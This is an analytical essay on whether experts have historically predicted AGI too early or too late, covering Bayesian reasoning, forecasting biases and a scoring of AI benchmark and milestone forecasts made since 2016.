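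### The alarm that always rings

If researchers would say AGI was near whether or not it was, their predictions are not evidence either way. It is therefore a mistake to argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have always said it was near. Similarly, if a smoke alarm goes off every evening, whether or not there is a fire, its owner should judge the risk of fire as if the alarm weren't there, and not conclude from the noise that the house is safe.

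Suppose that, on other evidence, someone gives a 20% chance to AGI within twenty years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Forecasters then announce that AGI is coming soon. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that forecasters would say "soon" if AGI were near, divided by the chance that they would say it if AGI were far off.

If forecasters would say "soon" 90% of the time whether AGI was near or far off, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that AGI is near stays at 20%. If they would say it 90% of the time when AGI was near and 60% of the time when it was far off, the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises to 27%. So a prediction of "soon" should slightly raise a listener's estimate, even if the forecasters would give a false alarm most of the time when AGI was far off.

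A forecast of "not soon" from these same forecasters would be more informative than a forecast of "soon". They would say "not soon" 10% of the time if AGI were near and 40% of the time if it were far off, so hearing it should cut the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 6%.

Hearing "soon" is evidence that AGI is far off only if the ratio is below 1, which means that forecasters say "soon" more often when AGI is distant than when it is near. This could happen if funders give less when progress is slow and researchers respond with bolder promises. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune*, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". With a ratio of 0.5, hearing "soon" would lower the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 11%.

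The record mostly points the other way, though. After the cuts of the 1970s, researchers stopped publishing near dates for human-level AI. Survey forecasts moved earlier most sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI really was improving quickly. A ratio somewhat above 1 fits this history better than one below 1.

Someone who believed in AGI within twenty years only because experts said so, and who then learns that experts always say so, should fall back on whatever the other evidence supports. The failed predictions give no reason to think AGI within twenty years is less likely than that evidence suggests. Bostrom likewise writes that the AI pioneers underestimated the technical difficulties, but that this leaves open how great those difficulties are and how much of the way remains.

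If experts always predicted half the true wait for AGI, their forecasts would still be very informative, because readers could double them and take "twenty years" to mean forty. But this correction requires knowing the size of the error, which nobody can measure until AGI arrives.

### Bias or bad luck?

We can't tell from the single event of AGI whether its forecasters are biased or unlucky, so we need other evidence. Armstrong and Sotala recommend scoring the partial predictions people make on the way to AGI, because a track record is at least some evidence that an expert knows the subject.

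Simon's ten-year predictions of 1957 are the best early example. Only three of the four can be scored, and all failed. Simon gave no probabilities, but if he thought each prediction was 80% likely and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all three failing was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The outcomes weren't independent, because all three relied on the same kind of program improving quickly. If they had to succeed or fail together, the chance was 20%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, so bad luck is possible but not a very good explanation.

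*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists more failed predictions, about self-driving cars (in 1958 and 2016), medical diagnosis and simulating the nervous system. It suggests that the experts failed to imagine all the ways development could stall. That may be right, but this is a list of failures, so it has the same weakness as a list of famous wrong dates for AGI. The paper also mentions experts who declared flight or spaceflight impossible shortly before someone achieved it, so choosing which failures to list can make experts look either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

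Even a complete record of someone's smaller predictions wouldn't show how well they can predict the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a certain exam score next year but badly calibrated on when AGI will arrive.

Excessive confidence is the other sign that a forecast failed through more than bad luck. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, for "c. 1994 ± 10". The middle date implied a median wait of 24 years. If the chance of success was the same every year, that median leaves about a 20% probability of still waiting in 2026, 56 years after the prediction, so bad luck could easily explain a miss on the middle date alone.

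Bad luck can't explain why Good's "± 10" failed. If he meant it as the standard deviation of a bell curve, he gave a date after 2026 less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. If he meant a range he was 90% sure of, the chance was less than one in a million.

An earlier forecast by Good holds up better, although its middle date was sooner. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. But this guess applied only if someone built one in the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on". That can mean only slightly more likely than not, so Good may have left a probability of 40% or more for a wait of over a century. Given that probability, it would not be very surprising if nobody had built one after 67 years.

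Forecasters can be overconfident without leaning towards early dates. A sceptic who had said "2150 ± 10" would be just as badly wrong if AGI arrived in 2035. The natural remedy for overconfidence is therefore a wider range, and Armstrong and Sotala recommended much more uncertainty in any timeline. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which relies on their analysis, calls the forecasters' track record "underwhelming" in a discussion of how much confidence timelines deserve.

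Widening a forecast to reflect greater uncertainty can make AGI in the next ten years more likely, as well as a very long wait, which people who cite the failed predictions may not expect. For example, given that AGI hasn't arrived by 2026, a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of ten years implies about a 1% chance that it arrives by 2036 and practically no chance that it arrives after 2100. With a standard deviation of 25 years, those chances rise to 9% and 6%.

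### The best case for bias

People who think the record does show bias can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that it doesn't explain the founders' errors. Censoring doesn't affect a group whose forecasts have all fallen due, and all six of the pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned collection had done so by 2010. If each had been equally likely to fall before or after the true date, the chance of all six being too early would have been 1 in 64. A constant yearly chance doesn't justify ranges as narrow as Good's, and Simon's shorter-term predictions went wrong in the same direction as his long-term one.

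This is a strong argument about the founders, though the figure of 1 in 64 overstates it. The six predictions came from a handful of people who shared ideas about how intelligence worked, so they may count as only one or two independent errors. Luck is still a poor explanation for the failed predictions by Simon and Good.

The argument is much harder to extend to today's forecasters. The resemblance Armstrong and Sotala saw between failed and open predictions doesn't help, for the reason AI Impacts gave. Armstrong and Sotala's point about missing feedback is stronger, because it doesn't depend on counting failures and so isn't affected by censoring. Simon got no feedback on his long-range forecasts, and people who predict AGI now get none either, so whatever distorted his judgement could also be distorting theirs.

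A lack of feedback can cause large errors in either direction, though. Forecasts will be too early on average only if something biases them in that direction, such as a habit of picturing how a project will succeed and overlooking how it could stall.

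## Why would experts expect AGI too soon?

The best-known bias that could make experts expect AGI too soon is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to take less time than similar projects took. Writers on AI have proposed several more specific causes. To explain why each generation would repeat the error, a cause must still affect people who know about it. It must also make forecasts too early more often than too late, and some popular explanations could cause errors in either direction.

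### Who joins the field

People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how this could distort forecasts. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on things unrelated to expertise, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, researchers will give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. The same selection happens within the field, since researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly.

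Suppose the evidence supports a date of 2050 for AGI, but differences in temperament spread researchers' predictions around that date with a standard deviation of ten years. If only the most optimistic tenth go into AGI research, their average prediction will be about 2032 and everyone else's about 2052. Nearly all of that gap comes from the AGI researchers' error, because a small group from one end of the range is much further from the middle than the large group that remains.

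The actual gap between the two groups' medians is similar, at about two decades. AI Impacts treats this as roughly the most that selection could explain, since wishful thinking and other biases may also contribute. Of the predictions behind these medians, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from anyone else, so an average of them mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

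But AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more, and AI Impacts concedes that it can't rule this out. According to its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups were only about five years apart, while the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. So the groups differ mainly in how many members expect a very long wait. This slightly favours selection, because someone who expects AGI in 2150 has little reason to spend a career on it. But inside knowledge would produce the same pattern if what insiders know mostly rules out the very long waits.

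Superforecasters provide a rough check, because most of them did not choose to work on AI. Those in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2047. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the team's interest in AI as both a strength and a weakness, because they knew more about it but people who think AI is important are also more likely to take an interest. ChatGPT also appeared between the two forecasts, which probably explains part of the difference.

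By spring 2026, outsiders no longer expected AGI later than experts did. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. If the experts' dates were still decades too early because optimists choose to work on AI, the superforecasters' dates should have been much later. This comparison is an imperfect test, because the experts include economists and policy researchers, who are less likely to have chosen their careers out of optimism about AI, and because superforecasters read what AI researchers write.

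Selection could easily persist even if everyone knew about it, because it needn't involve any mistake that forecasters could find by checking their own reasoning. To correct for it, AGI researchers would have to move their dates toward those of people they think know less, and few people do that willingly. But selection can also make forecasts too late. People who think AI is overrated go into other fields or become critics of it, and a poll of them would lean toward later dates.

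### The monkey and the moon

A researcher commits the first-step fallacy by assuming that success on a simple version of a problem will lead by continuous progress to the full solution. The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation. Researchers in that field solved many problems quickly and came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel pointed out that they had solved the simplest problems first and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

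Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the 1965 critique, took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats an analogy by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

Progress often stalled because of the combinatorial explosion. If a game allows thirty moves at each turn, a program that looks two turns ahead has to consider 900 sequences, but one that looks six turns ahead has to consider 729 million. A method that works well on a small version of a problem can therefore be useless on the full one. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in elementary geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine had done so by 1963.

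Names can make early progress in AI look greater than it is. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. When programs outscored people on question sets with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines said computers were becoming better than humans at reading.

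The fallacy is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Mitchell's examples include people who called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and others who called OpenAI's GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's methods contributed little to general AI. GPT-3, however, was an early version of the systems that now pass the Turing test and solve research-level mathematics, so the second claim looks correct. Both were impressive results in a limited area, and knowing about the fallacy wouldn't have been enough for anyone in 2021 to tell which one was a step toward general AI.

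Critics can also make the opposite mistake and see a barrier where progress is continuous. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) mocked Dreyfus for arguing that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. This is an opponent's summary of Dreyfus's argument, but robots have since played table tennis against people. Mitchell's own paper listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. That was true in 2021, but ChatGPT appeared the following year.

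Forecasters who learn about this fallacy should be able to correct for it, at least partly. The 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes used the term "first-step fallacy" and reported that most AI researchers had become cautious. So the fallacy explains the founders' optimism fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for those who came later and knew the term.

### Easy things are hard

Forecasters can also expect AGI too soon because they overlook parts of the problem. As Marvin Minsky wrote, "we're least aware of what our minds do best." People know that chess and algebra are difficult because they have to concentrate to do them, but they recognise faces and cross crowded rooms without effort and can't observe how they do it. Someone who lists the skills a machine would have to master will therefore tend to leave out some of the hardest.

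In 1988, Hans Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but can hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought evolution was the reason, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and the brain is not yet very good at it.

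Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds an explanation of why this surprises people. We judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of the average. Mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, while picking out the cats in a photograph looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. But a skill may vary little between people because evolution has refined it thoroughly, which also makes it difficult to reproduce. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining cats in photographs until the 2010s.

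Some AI researchers built their work on the assumption that effortless skills didn't matter. Herbert Simon said everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what the brain does in that second.

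Traces of the paradox remain in recent systems. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models tasks that economists use to make experimental subjects work. The models scored 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a picture, which people find tedious but not difficult. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and feel. Models and people did about equally well on most tasks, but on some the human experts agreed on more than 90% of the answers while the models averaged 30% to 80%.

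That last result supports a sceptical essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox properly. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, because they are dull, and avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they are hopeless. That leaves tasks that are easy for only one of them, which makes the two kinds of difficulty look like opposites. Sudoku, another task in *Artificial Effort*, is hard for people and was also hard for the models.

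The essay goes too far in denying that the paradox has any predictive power. In December 2024 Erdil used it to forecast that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research well before the work of plumbers and surgeons. The part about mathematics has held up very well. But the essay gives a good example of how the paradox can mislead people. Researchers used to cite computer vision as a typical hard problem, until deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book, so anyone who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have expected machine vision too late.

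Some of the unnoticed subproblems need new ideas, which nobody can schedule. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are fairly good at forecasting "grind" (work that takes effort but no new insight), at least for projects they aren't working on. Video game release dates, for example, are often optimistic but rarely absurd. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In 2012, they took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. They added that AGI is even harder to forecast, because the hypothesis is clearly stated, while nobody knows which insights AGI would need.

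A forecast that leaves out a necessary insight will usually be too early, but one that allows a century for the insight may be far too late. A forecaster who knows about the paradox can allow extra time for perception and movement, or can forecast a kind of AGI that doesn't need a body. Knowing about it doesn't help much with problems that nobody has noticed yet, because a forecaster can only add a margin for those and guess its size.

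### Judgement without feedback

Psychologists have studied the conditions under which experts' judgements deserve trust. Armstrong and Sotala combine those from James Shanteau's 1992 work with those from a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The table compares two kinds of forecast on six of these conditions.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Tomorrow's weather | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
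| The task repeats | Every day | Once |
| They get prompt feedback | Within a day | None until AGI arrives |
| They agree on what they are judging | Yes | No, since definitions differ |
| They can split the problem into parts | Yes | Partly |
| They have objective methods and aids | Many | Few |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala find only the last condition clearly favourable for AGI. AI researchers get plenty of practice and feedback at building AI systems, but not at forecasting progress. Grace and colleagues say that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but that they are not experts in forecasting. 80,000 Hours points out that a person can publish many papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without ever thinking about how fast the whole field is moving.

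A lack of feedback doesn't by itself make forecasters expect AGI too soon, but it can leave an error from another source uncorrected. Simon would presumably have learned from any mistakes if he could have forecast AGI fifty times and seen each result, but he had only one attempt, with a deadline twenty years away.

Knowing that they lack feedback doesn't solve the problem for forecasters either. They can get some feedback indirectly by making short-term forecasts about AI, or by breaking the long-term forecast into parts they can check. They can also write down their criteria and combine them with a simple formula, which in many fields works better than asking the expert directly. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of forecasters did none of this. They listed one of Armstrong's own forecasts, from 2007, among those based only on feeling.

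### Money and attention

Predicting that AGI is near attracts funding, press coverage and recruits. MIT's Patrick Winston made his remark about "ever-increasing exaggeration" as a warning, when money was plentiful again. "We're being whipsawed by our history," he told *Fortune* in 1982, and he worried that a new fad would create "romantic expectations" and then another great disappointment. This is good evidence that researchers felt pressure to exaggerate, because Winston was describing his own field and had little to gain by admitting it. It doesn't show how many of those who exaggerated believed what they said.

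The audience may also affect what experts predict. In 1961, Claude Shannon was cautious when he spoke to fellow specialists. But in a filmed remark from the same year, which Mitchell quotes, he said he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. He may have tried to please a wider audience, or he may have thought such a robot would be much simpler than a machine as intelligent as a person. His date was too early in either case, although he was one of the most cautious of the early researchers.

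Company leaders have the most to gain today from predicting that AGI will come soon. 80,000 Hours reported that in early 2025 they were saying it would arrive in two to five years. A year later, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it about twenty years later than the leaders had said. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded the leaders' claims as marketing spin, and that they help justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

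The gap alone doesn't show that money caused it, because company leaders are also selected for optimism and see new systems before anyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that people outside for-profit companies have made equally strong predictions. Money also doesn't explain Shane Legg's forecasts well. In 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind and had investors, he predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In 2011, after founding the company, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a slightly later date. His belief seems to have led him to start the company, which is an example of selection. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders, though too optimistic, have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

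Of these causes, incentives are the most likely to persist even when people know about past errors. A chief executive who knows about Simon's error may still need to raise money. But incentives mainly distort what people say in public. A researcher who fills in a survey gains almost nothing by naming a near date, so incentives explain press quotations better than they explain survey medians.

Career pressures can also favour caution. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, during an AI winter, people advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications. A young researcher who privately expected AGI within thirty years would have been unwise to say so then. If these pressures change with the state of the field, they should produce bold forecasts in some decades and timid ones in others, rather than the same error in every generation.

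### A target that moves

Some researchers complain instead that their forecasts came true and nobody gave them credit. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, which is often called the AI effect. This happened to chess after Deep Blue won. In 1984, when expert systems were making money, the *Fortune* writer whom Muehlhauser quotes said they had no better claim to "intelligence" than many ordinary programs, since they couldn't learn.

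If this explanation is right, the forecasters may not have made any error. Someone who predicted in 1960 that machines would do everything then regarded as intelligent could be correct in 1997 and still seem to have expected AGI too soon, because people had come to expect more of an intelligent machine. Knowing about this effect would help forecasters only if they fixed a test in advance and everyone agreed to honour it.

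Changing the test is sometimes justified, though. When programs beat people on the reading tests, Mitchell argued that the tests had never measured reading in general, and that programs could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. A test can reasonably stand in for a skill until someone builds a machine that passes it without having the skill. Similarly, 80,000 Hours now considers the definition in the Metaculus question about general AI too strict, because it requires robotics, and also too weak, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

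People also loosen the definition of the goal. Mitchell mentions attempts to "redefine 'full self-driving' into existence" after carmakers missed their 2020 deadlines. A company that declares its latest model to be AGI may be doing the same, and a looser definition makes forecasts of a distant AGI look too late.

Changing definitions of AI are a poor defence of the field's founders. Simon predicted when a computer would become world chess champion, a test nobody could redefine, and his date was still thirty years too early.

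## Have forecasts made since 2016 been too early or too late?

Simon made only one forecast of AGI, but forecasters since 2016 have made many predictions about smaller milestones, a good number of which can now be checked. They predicted test scores, revenue and the dates when AI would do particular tasks, so they could be wrong in either direction. Panels of researchers and superforecasters have mostly predicted that progress would come later than it did, the opposite of the founders' mistake. Several famous people made predictions that were too early, especially about AI replacing whole professions.

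### Thirty-two tasks

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers, treating the year in which respondents gave each task a 50% chance as their forecast.

The 2016 forecasts did well. The researchers predicted that AI would play championship poker in 2019 and write a high-school history essay in 2023, and both happened on time. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, five years later than it did. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote.

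Alexander counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late, but his table seems to contain at least seven that were too early, because five tasks were overdue and two more had arrived a year late. The essay is also inconsistent about whether AI had matched people at transcribing speech. These corrections shift the count slightly toward too early, but the errors he could measure were at most about five years.

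The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so a check in 2023 could only catch forecasts that were too late. This partly explains why the 2022 forecasts look far worse, with nine tasks arriving before their forecast dates and none after. AGI forecasts have the reverse censoring problem, since only those that were too early can be caught so far.

The low end of the researchers' ranges is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as they did. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect only about three such surprises among 32 tasks, even after every date had passed. Three of the nine tasks had been achieved before the survey, including the poker victory, so some respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder. Another five came from ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed. The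 researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Their forecasts were clearly too late, but most of the evidence for this comes from a single system.

Alexander suspects that the researchers chose a number of years that sounded sensible. In both surveys they put moderately hard tasks about five to ten years away, and the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later between the surveys. That habit happened to produce good dates in 2016, but by 2022 AI could already do many of the moderately hard tasks or was months from doing them. The researchers also predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks poorly, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

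### A tournament on exam scores

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also answered short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
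| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too late on all four, but their errors were not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four results. If the results count as one surprise, the superforecasters gave it roughly a one-in-ten chance and the experts one in four, and a miss of that size would not by itself discredit either group.

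The same people expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had expected. So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

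Across all the short-range questions, superforecasters did about as well as experts did in their own fields. However, neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these rules do well on rare events and on quantities that change slowly. A superforecaster who has learned to expect little change on geopolitical questions may carry that habit over to AI, where it works badly.

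Experts don't always forecast AI better than other people do. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast benchmark scores, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected too little progress in 2023 and experts expected even less. Alexander reports that Metaculus forecasts on 56 AI questions beat Laplace's rule by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points on questions of all kinds. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may just ask harder questions about it.

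### Forecasts a year or two ahead

Epoch AI scored forecasts from 421 volunteers, who should have been less cautious because most of them expected human-level AI within about fifteen years. Around the start of 2025, they forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. In the table, a forecast that was too high counts as too early, because AI had not yet reached the predicted level.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
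|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too early |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too late |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too late |
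| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too late |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too early |

These are good forecasts of the benchmarks, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath owes much to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered earlier. According to figures from the AI Futures Project, two thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, when they could take o3's score into account.

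The volunteers also underestimated how much risk OpenAI would find in its models. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose.

Some forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel proved too low almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five of only 15 problems, and the Institute notes that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it looks from the percentages, but the forecast was still much too low.

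In April 2026 the panel forecast progress on a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

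Todd, who sits on the panel, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's in October 2026. He had expected faster progress than most panelists, predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of the five formal forecasts he scored, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were much too late.

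Todd blames two mistakes. First, he assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to its older, slower pace. Second, he treated low scores as slow progress. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects the same gain in points will forecast 6% for the next year, while someone who expects another doubling will forecast 8%. Two years later, their forecasts will be 10% and 32%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that OpenAI's models rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, before o3 scored 87.5% that December. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

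### A problem of Millennium Prize rank

The largest errors were in mathematics. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 they expected such theorems in 2045 and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050. By December 2024, the median forecast for a comparable problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

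In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a solution to one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, though Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. djbinder (2026) says in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

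The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the statement it proves. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, running a second, independently written checker on the results, and finding no errors.

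The 2054 forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. Some of the error could be bad luck, but if researchers thought success was equally likely in every year, a median wait of thirty years implied only about a 4% chance of a solution within two years. Todd's own forecast had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had done better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But the experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. The panel's question was also easier, because AI only had to help substantially.

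Mathematicians were surprised as well. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems, and *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict progress like this. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

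### Radiologists, drivers and chief executives

The best-known forecast that was too early is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and the country still has too few.

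Those figures are stronger evidence against Hinton's advice than against his forecast. Anyone who had followed the advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists would have made the shortage worse. But his forecast was that software would be better at the work, and a headcount doesn't measure that. Software could read scans better than a doctor while the hospital still needed the doctor to choose the scans and treat the patient.

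Carmakers made a similar mistake when they promised full self-driving by 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in one carefully mapped part of Phoenix in October 2020, but nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere.

The ledger also marks three forecasts by company leaders for 2025 as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The sample is poor because five is a tiny number and the site deliberately logs the most attention-grabbing predictions. The site also uses other AI models to check its grades.

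Pass-or-fail grading also doesn't show how late the events were. Todd finds that the leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. By his scoring, they did better than the AI experts, who did better than the superforecasters and the public. But that ranking comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, when someone who always says "very soon" will do well. The same habit led to years of error on driverless cars, where progress was slow. Most of the leaders' predicted dates for AGI itself have not yet arrived.

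### AI 2027 at three quarters of its speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over its own research and become superintelligent. It contains far more checkable detail than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with the pace their scenario had predicted. In February 2026 they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. At 65%, a change that the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

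Individual predictions differed widely from the average. AI 2027 predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecasters also now think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had believed. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than the leading company in the scenario, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

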